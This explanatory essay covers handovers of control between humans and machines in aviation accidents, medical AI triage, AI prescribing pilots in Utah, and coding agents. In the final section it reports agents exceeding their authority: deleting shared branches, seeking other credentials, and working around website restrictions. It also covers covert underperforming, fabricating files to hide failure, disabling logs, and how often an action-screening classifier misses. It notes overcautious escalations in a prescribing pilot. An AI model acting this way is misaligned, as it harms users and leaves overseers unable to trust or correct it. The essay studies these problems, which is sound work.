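Suppose each of two sensors fails on one flight in 10,000, independently of the other. If MCAS relies on one sensor, it could act wrongly on one flight in 10,000. If it acts only when both agree, it could act wrongly on at most one flight in 100 million. It would then be unavailable on about two flights in 10,000, but this matters little because most flights never need it. The calculation doesn't hold if the same event affects both sensors.

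### Air France 447: control without warning

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked several of its airspeed probes at about the same time. When the speed readings stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected and gave control to the two copilots. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier.

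According to the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, and nobody survived. One copilot had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings became valid again after about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never recognised that the aircraft had stalled.

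The autopilot had good reason to disconnect because it no longer had reliable airspeed readings. But the pilots had to take over the controls and diagnose the problem immediately. Neither copilot had trained to handle unreliable airspeed or fly by hand at high altitude. The computers also switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. In a general discussion of automation, The Air Current lists an autopilot disconnecting with little warning as a common way people lose track of a situation.

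The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which could have made the action seem wrong.

The copilots also lost track of who was flying. Their control sticks were not mechanically linked, so neither could feel the other's movements. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, one copilot announced a change of control and took priority, but the other took it back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned soon afterwards but did not identify the stall either.

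The pilots had more time than drivers usually get in takeover experiments, and they had their hands on the controls within seconds, but they did not understand the aircraft's condition. They would have had a safer starting point if the handover had included a list of the failed readings and an instruction to hold the nose and engine power steady while they investigated. Procedures for unreliable airspeed already recommended fixed settings like these, but the crew never began the checklist.

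### Comparing the cases

| Case | Machine's information | Time available | Ease of override | Did the crew know who was in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Good | 36 seconds after the advisory | Easy, because the pilots flew the manoeuvre | They knew who was flying, but one crew disagreed about whom to obey |
| Auto GCAS | Good, if the map and position are right | A few seconds | A switch on the stick | Yes, if conscious |
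| Autoland | Right about the cabin, wrong about the pilots | About 20 minutes | Easy, but all or nothing | Yes, but people on the ground did not |
| 737 MAX | One faulty sensor | Minutes in total, seconds for each correction | Hard without a correct diagnosis | Not on the Lion Air flight |
| Air France 447 | Unreliable speed readings for about a minute | Over four minutes | Pilots already had control | Not consistently |

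Making a machine easy to override helps only if the human is more likely to be right. The Tupolev's crew had no trouble overriding the machine's advice, even though it was good. In the Lion Air accident the machine was wrong, and the crew struggled to override it. An override switch is therefore a poor substitute for giving the machine better information or telling the crew which source to trust.

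How much time a person needs after taking control depends on how much they have to work out. More time didn't reliably produce a better result. The Air France crew had over four minutes but spent them misunderstanding the problem. Auto GCAS can succeed with three seconds because its task is narrow and it already has the data it needs.

For Dana's warehouse, the cases support requiring two independent temperature readings before a robot takes over routing. The robot should also report the readings and who now has control, without guessing why she hasn't answered. But the cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor in the table contributed to the outcome.

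### Why accident records mislead

Calculating how often transfers of control fail requires the total number of transfers, but investigators look into accidents far more often than successful transfers. Suppose one type of autopilot hands over control ten million times, with ten crashes, and another does so 1,000 times, with one crash. The accident files contain ten times as many failures of the first type, although its handovers are 1,000 times less likely to end in a crash.

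The BEA examined about a dozen cases in which other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and landed safely, so the loss of readings alone didn't make the crash of Air France flight 447 inevitable. Most of these flights would have attracted little attention if flight 447 had not crashed. After the Autoland landing, the US National Transportation Safety Board was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, according to a press report copied in *La prima volta dell'Autoland*.

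Counts of successes can also mislead. The number of pilots saved by Auto GCAS doesn't show how often it interrupted a pilot who had the situation under control. Data from routine flights can correct for the selection bias in both accident records and counts of successes. The radar study of TCAS included advisories that ended safely, so it found widespread non-compliance that a list of collisions would have missed.

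A crew can recover from a fault without recording what the next crew needs to know. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely in Jakarta. Indonesia's investigators found that the maintenance log didn't mention the continuous stall warning or the checklist this crew had used. The next crew took off with the faulty sensor still in place and no record of what had stopped MCAS.

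## Medical AI that decides, defers or escalates

Screening programmes and clinics record routine cases as well as failures, so their records, unlike accident files, can be used to calculate the share of ordinary decisions an AI gets right. Medical AI works under three main arrangements. In the most cautious, the AI advises and a clinician decides; for example, software marks a suspicious area on a scan and a radiologist judges it. In the second, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a clinician. In the third, the AI decides alone, but only within a fixed list of conditions and treatments.

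When an AI only advises, the clinician stays in charge, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams working this way tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is more accurate than the human. Dividing cases between the AI and the clinician could avoid this if there is a good way to tell which of them should handle each case.

### How a screening system chooses which scans to pass on

CoDoC, an early system for dividing cases, is an add-on to an AI that scores scans for signs of disease. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, call the method complementarity-driven deferral because it looks for cases where the clinician is strong and the AI is weak, and the reverse. CoDoC learns from the AI's score for each past scan, between 0 and 1, along with the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It then estimates whether the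 AI or the clinicians are more reliable at each score. For a new scan, it needs only the score. If it estimates that the AI is more reliable at that score, it accepts the AI's answer, and otherwise it sends the scan to clinicians. This is a practical version of the deferral rule that Mozannar and Sontag analysed.

Before data can be used to judge whether an AI or radiologists are more reliable, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. As a made-up example, suppose 8,000 past scans had scores below 0.1. If the AI had cleared them all, it would have missed 8 cancers. Radiologists missed 3 of these but raised 80 false alarms. The AI would have made far fewer errors, 8 against 83. But if one missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, the AI's errors are equivalent to 160 false alarms and the radiologists' to 140, so the scans should go to the radiologists.

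The CoDoC researchers held the rate of missed cancers constant when they tested the system on British breast-screening data, where two radiologists normally read each scan and a further review settles disagreements. CoDoC gave 25 per cent fewer false positives than this procedure and cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of the five commercial AI systems tested, so the benefit depends on the underlying AI.

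These results come from replaying old cases in which the clinicians' opinions were already on file, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting as hypothetical. A replay can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew they were seeing only the scans the AI had found difficult. They might read more carefully, or they might suspect cancer too often.

### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a more cautious form of triage on real patients. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score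 that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

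Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that screening found, with interval cancers counted in the total.

Radiologists in the AI group made 44 per cent fewer readings, and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports the same figure. The reduction comes mostly from having one radiologist read scans that two would otherwise read. If the AI sends one scan in ten to two radiologists and the rest to one, 1,000 scans need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a reduction of 45 per cent.

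The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than some of the coverage suggests. ecancer reports that AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12 per cent, but the rates in HealthDay (2026) amount to about 82 women with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was appreciably worse than two radiologists on this measure, and it found that it was not.

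The increase in cancers found at screening is much clearer: about 76 more women had a cancer detected. If all of those cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. Some of the rest were probably cancers that the next screening would have caught, and finding those earlier is a real gain. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have harmed anyone, and treating those does harm. Both kinds count as successes in the sensitivity figure.

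In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every scan, even those with the lowest scores. The AI decided how much human attention each woman's scan would get and left the diagnosis to people. MASAI is therefore strong evidence for letting an AI allocate attention, but only indirect evidence for CoDoC's further step of letting it settle some scans with no human reading. If the AI in MASAI gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist could still find it, whereas no one would check the scans that the AI settled under CoDoC. The trial also introduced triage and the marks on the scans together, so how much each contributed to the extra detection is unknown.

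### When the AI is more accurate on average

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science*, announced as *Building Medical Superintelligence*, that found a much larger gap between machine and human. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents as a simulated panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses before settling on one. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

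Microsoft had announced a similar result before. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that the system solved up to 85 per cent of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. The physicians in that test had no books or colleagues to consult. The AI's score has hardly changed since, while the physicians' score is much higher, so the physicians' working conditions probably explain part of the earlier gap.

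It may seem to follow that the AI should decide and the physician should step aside. But the averages don't show which of them is right about a particular patient. If their errors were unrelated, 100 cases would divide up like this:

| | Very hard cases | More typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 38 |
| Only the AI right | 53 | 42 |
| Only the physician right | 6 | 9 |
| Neither right | 11 | 11 |

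Someone who always knew whether to believe the AI or the physician would get 89 per cent of either set right. A physician who always replaced the AI's answer with their own would bring accuracy on the hard cases back down to 36 per cent. To improve accuracy, the physician has to override the AI in the 6 cases where only the physician is right, without overriding it in many of the 53 where only the AI is right. In practice, cases the AI gets wrong are probably difficult for a generalist too, which would leave even fewer cases where an override helps.

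These figures suggest that when a generalist disagrees with the system about a hard case, the system is more likely to be right, and the generalist should take that seriously. How far this applies in a hospital is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is still to come. The physicians and the AI both worked from a written case, whereas a clinician at the bedside can notice when a patient leaves things out or looks much sicker than the notes suggest. The physicians in the study were also a weaker comparison than the care such patients usually get. The Chinese technology site IT之家 observes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that specialists or multidisciplinary teams normally handle cases this complex, and the study left them out.

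Diagnosis also differs from aisle 7 in that there is often time to settle a disagreement. If the system suspects a rare infection and the physician suspects a drug reaction, they can order a test to distinguish the two, or call a specialist, without first deciding which of them is in charge. An extra test adds to the bill, but International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the AI's tests had a lower estimated cost than the physicians', so the total might still be lower with one more test in disputed cases.

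### Prescribing from a fixed list

Utah has gone further and is preparing to let AI systems decide alone. A state office can temporarily waive particular rules for a company that wants to try something the law doesn't provide for. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot under such a waiver, in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) covered the approval in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* for Becker's Hospital Review.

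In Utah's acne pilot, patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI can choose only from treatment plans that people approved beforehand. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the list contains only creams and other topical treatments, and that the pilot excludes children and severe acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that a case goes to a clinician if the patient needs a pill or doesn't improve. These escalation triggers are like those for a hospital's rapid response team. Automating them removes the risk that staff will hesitate to call, but the software can still fail to detect that a trigger applies.

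Oversight loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient.
2. Up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician reviews only a sample.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) lists the company's conditions for moving up a stage: at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. In this account, the final sample is 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample.

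This resembles how surgeons in a trauma unit lend authority to residents, except that the steps are public and nobody has to judge in the moment how far to trust the junior. The AI earns authority through its track record rather than its stated confidence, so the scheme depends on how much can be learned from that record.

### How much 100 reviewed cases can miss

Suppose physicians review 100 of an AI's prescriptions and find no serious errors. The AI's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, it would make about 300 serious errors if it treated 10,000 patients. The table gives the same calculation for lower rates.

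| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 cases | Chance of none in 500 cases | Errors in the next 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost zero | 300 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 10 |

The first 100 patients can therefore reveal a bad system but provide little evidence that a system is very safe. Five hundred cases with no serious errors found lower the upper limit to about 0.6 per cent, or 60 errors in 10,000 patients. These limits hold only if the physicians recognise every serious error they review. If they catch only half, the limits double to about 6 per cent after 100 cases and 1.2 per cent after 500.

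Adverse events are an even weaker guide in the first stage. If the AI proposes a harmful cream and a physician rejects it, no adverse event occurs, so the record reflects the performance of the AI and the physicians together. To learn how the AI would do alone, the state needs to examine the prescriptions the physicians rejected and how dangerous each one would have been. The 95 per cent agreement target doesn't measure that danger, because it counts a minor disagreement about strength the same as a dangerous mistake.

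Random sampling in the last stage will miss most rare errors. If the AI makes 10 serious errors in 10,000 prescriptions and a physician checks 1,000 of the prescriptions at random, there is a 35 per cent chance that the sample includes none of the errors. Reviewing every reported side effect helps only with errors that patients notice, and would not catch a skin cancer that the system mistook for a stubborn spot.

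Nolla also has evidence from before the launch. Its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases, and the company says clinicians agreed with over 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases. Ten thousand cases could reveal much rarer errors than the pilot's first 500, provided they resemble the cases the app will handle and someone independent checked the answers.

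For acne, the short list of drugs probably protects patients more than the staged review does. The worst mistake a system can make when it can only prescribe creams is fairly mild in most cases, so an error rate that would be intolerable for heart drugs may be acceptable here. It would be a mistake to use the same patient counts, 100 and 500, as the standard for a list of more dangerous drugs.

### Results so far

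Nolla's pilot is too recent to have produced many results, but Utah has an older one. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar staged review, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

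Over the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31 per cent of the escalations were overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal too readily in about 6, by the first reviewer's standard, and escalated unnecessarily in about 9. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and says "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

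The state also gives a higher figure of 97 per cent, the share of renewals that either the first reviewer or a second one found appropriate. But a second physician looked only at cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. Some of the 91 per cent that the first reviewer approved might have failed if someone had rechecked them too.

The State of Utah's slide presentation *Healthcare AI* offers a better yardstick, the rate at which reviewers agree with each other, and they agree with the AI about as often. This is encouraging, but the reviewers and the AI could both be wrong, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about dizziness, a reviewer would have no reason to suspect that the dose was too high. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.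 The state has since started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Seven months in, according to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal, so the AI had not yet held any decision authority. The published results show a good record for the AI as an adviser, but they don't show what happens when no physician reviews a prescription before it goes out.

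### Who grants the authority, and who can withdraw it

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one, and promised to involve the board more in future. Board members did help prepare Nolla's pilot. A staged scheme can be trusted only if the people who decide when each stage ends can be trusted, and doctors with no stake in the company are well placed to ask what its agreement figures leave out.

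The written terms make it easy to withdraw the AI's authority. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either side end the pilot at any time and for any reason, so the state doesn't have to prove first that the AI is unsafe. It also requires the company to send monthly reports that include how often physicians agreed with the AI's approvals and its refusals.

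Responsibility for mistakes was less clear at first. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, found Doctronic's contract murky about the company's accountability if its AI injures someone. Utah's later *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from its AI's outputs. This establishes who is responsible for a decision before the AI makes it, as tracing requires.

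The state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may count as a medical device that needs federal review. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted system without the scrutiny that the original received. Doctronic's co-founder has said that the company can tune the AI to approve more renewals now that physicians have found some of its escalations overcautious. That may well be sensible, but the looser system would approve cases that the present one escalates, and the AI has no record of deciding those cases. If authority depends on a track record, physicians should again approve those renewals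 in advance until the new version has a record of its own.

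## Software agents in use: the rules they are given and what they did

General-purpose software agents can misjudge their authority more easily than a system that can prescribe only from a short list of creams. They run commands, edit files and send messages, and nobody can list in advance every decision they will face. Their developers therefore write general rules about when a model should act, ask, refuse or accept correction, and train the model to follow them.

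### Rules for acting, asking and refusing

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models as the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, announcing the revision, explains that models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, but should remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

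OpenAI's Model Spec ranks who can direct a model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Before the revision, OpenAI had defended this chain of command by arguing that if models obeyed only the instructions that seemed good for society, they would be applying OpenAI's view of what is good, and the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

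The revised rules also cover cases where a model predicts a person's wishes better than the person does. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules' example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. A good prediction therefore gives the model a reason to speak up but no authority to act, which is close to Estlund's position on experts.

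Mowshowitz describes other rules that require the model to support correction and shutdown, and to report any disagreement with a decision or any sign that oversight has failed. The model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action to another agent. It should also treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. However, OpenAI moved a rule about controlling side effects to a lower rank, where a user can explicitly override it.

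An earlier update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The section addresses agents that overestimate their abilities, but a model can only be clear about limits it can estimate.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally gives human oversight of AI priority over Claude's other values, including its own ethical judgement. Claude may refuse a task as a conscientious objector and argue against a decision, but it may not resist correction by lying, committing sabotage or escaping its developers' control. Because waiting for an answer can delay a long task, Claude should look for ways to ask a human questions while it carries on with other work. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action.

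The two companies differ more in method than in what they want a model to do in a case like aisle 7. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Under either document, a robot should tell Dana about the hot rack and could refuse to carry solvent past it. It is less clear whether the robot could reroute the second robot while she is on the phone. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The warehouse could settle this case by putting the 80-degree rule in its own instructions, since both companies let businesses direct the models they deploy, within limits.

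### Delegating task by task, and the legal right to override

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes deciding how much authority an agent gets for each task, rather than by a fixed order of rank. It defines delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work. The right amount of control depends on the task, such as whether anyone can check the result or undo it. For example, an agent might be free to draft an email but need approval to send it, because sending is irreversible.

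For irreversible tasks, they recommend a steeper "authority gradient", meaning a bigger gap in authority between whoever delegates the task and whoever does it. But they also cite research from aviation and medicine in which steep gradients stopped junior staff from voicing concerns. An agent trained to follow instructions may be similarly reluctant to challenge them. Tighter control over irreversible actions could therefore make an agent less likely to object to a bad order, unless its developers train it to object.

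Tomašev and colleagues also worry about the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that an agent carries out without questioning them. They argue that in current systems this includes almost anything that doesn't break a firm safety rule. The danger increases when agents delegate to one another. If each handover preserves the user's intention 95 per cent of the time, five handovers preserve it only 77 per cent of the time. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and then to challenge it or ask a human to verify it.

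Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires firms to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and intervene in, override or reverse what it does. The Act's high-risk uses are in areas such as hiring and credit, so an ordinary coding agent may well not be covered.

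Article 14 gives people the power to override the system whether or not their judgement is better, but doesn't require them to approve every action. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is expected of them at each decision. A firm could give someone the authority to stop a system, and a working button to do it with, even if that person has no idea when to press it.

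### How people supervise coding agents

Some of the best data on how people use their authority over agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience level. A turn here runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needs no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
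| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

These trends are compatible because someone who approves each action can reject a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while experienced users tend to let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder plays down the increase in interruptions, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

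Some of the change may have causes other than better supervision. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, so automatic approval may have increased partly because people learned to change the settings. Experienced users may also take on harder projects, which need more correction. People who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, the point at which automatic approval passed 40 per cent.

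The agent also hands decisions back. Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its own stops increase faster with complexity than users' interruptions do. It offers the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of its stops, asks for missing access or credentials in 12 per cent, and seeks approval before acting in 11 per cent.

Anthropic suggests that Claude therefore has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The benchmarks in which agents overlooked missing information support that caution, because an agent can ask more questions on hard tasks and still fail to ask the important ones.

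Among Anthropic's other customers, who build their own agents on its models, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. About 0.8 per cent of actions seemed irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 million sessions from June 2026 of GitHub Copilot, another coding agent. The sessions averaged about 58 calls to a language model, 761 million in total, with nearly one tool action per call. Users gave instructions only occasionally, and each instruction set off a long run of automatic steps.

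### From approving each action to automatic screening

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. A second AI model, the classifier, checks actions that could do damage, and the agent goes ahead unless the classifier blocks them. In October the company said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

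The main reason was approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many harmless actions stop reading the requests carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

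An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could actually run. The testers rejected the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
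|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so the human check added almost nothing. The testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An average Copilot session has roughly 50 steps, though most tools don't ask for approval at every step.

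The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to protect, so a developer who could lose a week's work might review actions more carefully. But many developers had already stopped reviewing actions at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and for those users automatic screening adds a safeguard.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This rule depends on the agent's recent history, not on its confidence. When the agent runs with no one present, it stops altogether.

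The classifier also has to determine what the user has authorised. It treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It also checks the instructions an agent gives to its sub-agents, because a sub-agent receives them as if they came from the user, and an action the user never requested could otherwise appear authorised. This check is a practical way to address part of the problem with long chains of delegation.

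In an early test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

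Later results were more favourable to automatic screening. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automatic screening. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

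### Agents that misjudged their authority

In many of the incidents that developers have reported, the agent was able to take an action but wrong about whether it was allowed to. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to clean up old branches (separate versions of a project's code) and deleted branches on a shared server. Another was told to cancel a job, guessed from its name which one the user meant, and tried to delete it. A third lacked access to something it needed and looked for other credentials without asking.

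In each case, the user could have answered a question from the agent in a few seconds. The agents seem to have treated the user's goal as permission to do whatever might achieve it. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and warns that it is hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving.

Some mistakes about authority are especially serious because they remove the means of detecting later ones. Disabling a system's logs is an example, and the classifier has a default rule against it. If an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a file, its supervisor can still notice the loss and correct the agent. If it disables monitoring, the supervisor may keep trusting it with decisions they would otherwise take back.

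The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had already halted external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents that it disclosed in July.

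An obstacle may be a limit that someone set deliberately or an accident, such as a page that fails to load, and an agent can't always tell which. Persistence usually helps when a page fails to load, but training that rewards finished tasks may also teach an agent to get past deliberate limits. If the agent stops and reports the obstacle, a person who knows why it is there can decide whether the agent should continue. This takes extra time when the obstacle is an accident, but it keeps the agent from overriding someone's decision without their knowledge.

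Written rules and training don't reliably prevent these mistakes. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, yet the agent told to cancel a job guessed which one to cancel. Unauthorised actions have also disrupted the company's own work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July, and briefly paused its in-house tests of such models.

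### Working badly instead of refusing

An agent that objects to a task can also take a decision away from people by doing the work badly. Tomašev and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The experiments show that models can do this, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues cite related research in which agents hid that they had failed at a task, for example by fabricating files.

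A refusal returns the decision to a human. The researcher learns that the work hasn't been done and can explain its purpose, change the task, give it to someone else or drop it. If the agent secretly does poor work instead, the researcher believes it tried its best. When a promising safety method then fails, they may abandon it without knowing that the agent's poor work caused the failure. In effect, the agent has overridden the decision to do the research while the researcher still appears to be in charge.

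Anthropic's constitution makes the same distinction. It allows Claude to decline a task openly but asks it not to withhold effort in secret.

Covert underperformance is also hard to detect, because capable agents often fail even when they try. Suppose an agent completes 20 per cent of hard tasks when it tries its best and 10 per cent when it holds back. It fails most of them either way, so a single failure is very weak evidence that it held back. If the tasks were independent, a team would need to grade about 200 done at full effort and 200 done while holding back to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

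Deference alone wouldn't solve this. An agent could leave its off switch working and accept every correction while still misleading people about how hard it had tried, so truthfulness needs its own place in Nayebi's ranking of values.

### What company figures can establish

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products. These companies can see millions of sessions that outside researchers can't, so their figures are valuable for measuring how often something happens, such as users interrupting an agent. Their admissions that agents misbehaved are also fairly credible, since a company has little to gain from inventing an embarrassing incident.

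The number of incidents a company discloses is much less informative. Suppose a company finds three cases. There were probably about six if its monitoring detects half of all such cases, but about 30 if it detects one in ten. A company that improves its monitoring may therefore report more incidents than a rival whose agents behave worse. Nobody can calculate an incident rate from the reports without knowing how many cases the monitoring misses and how much work the agents did.

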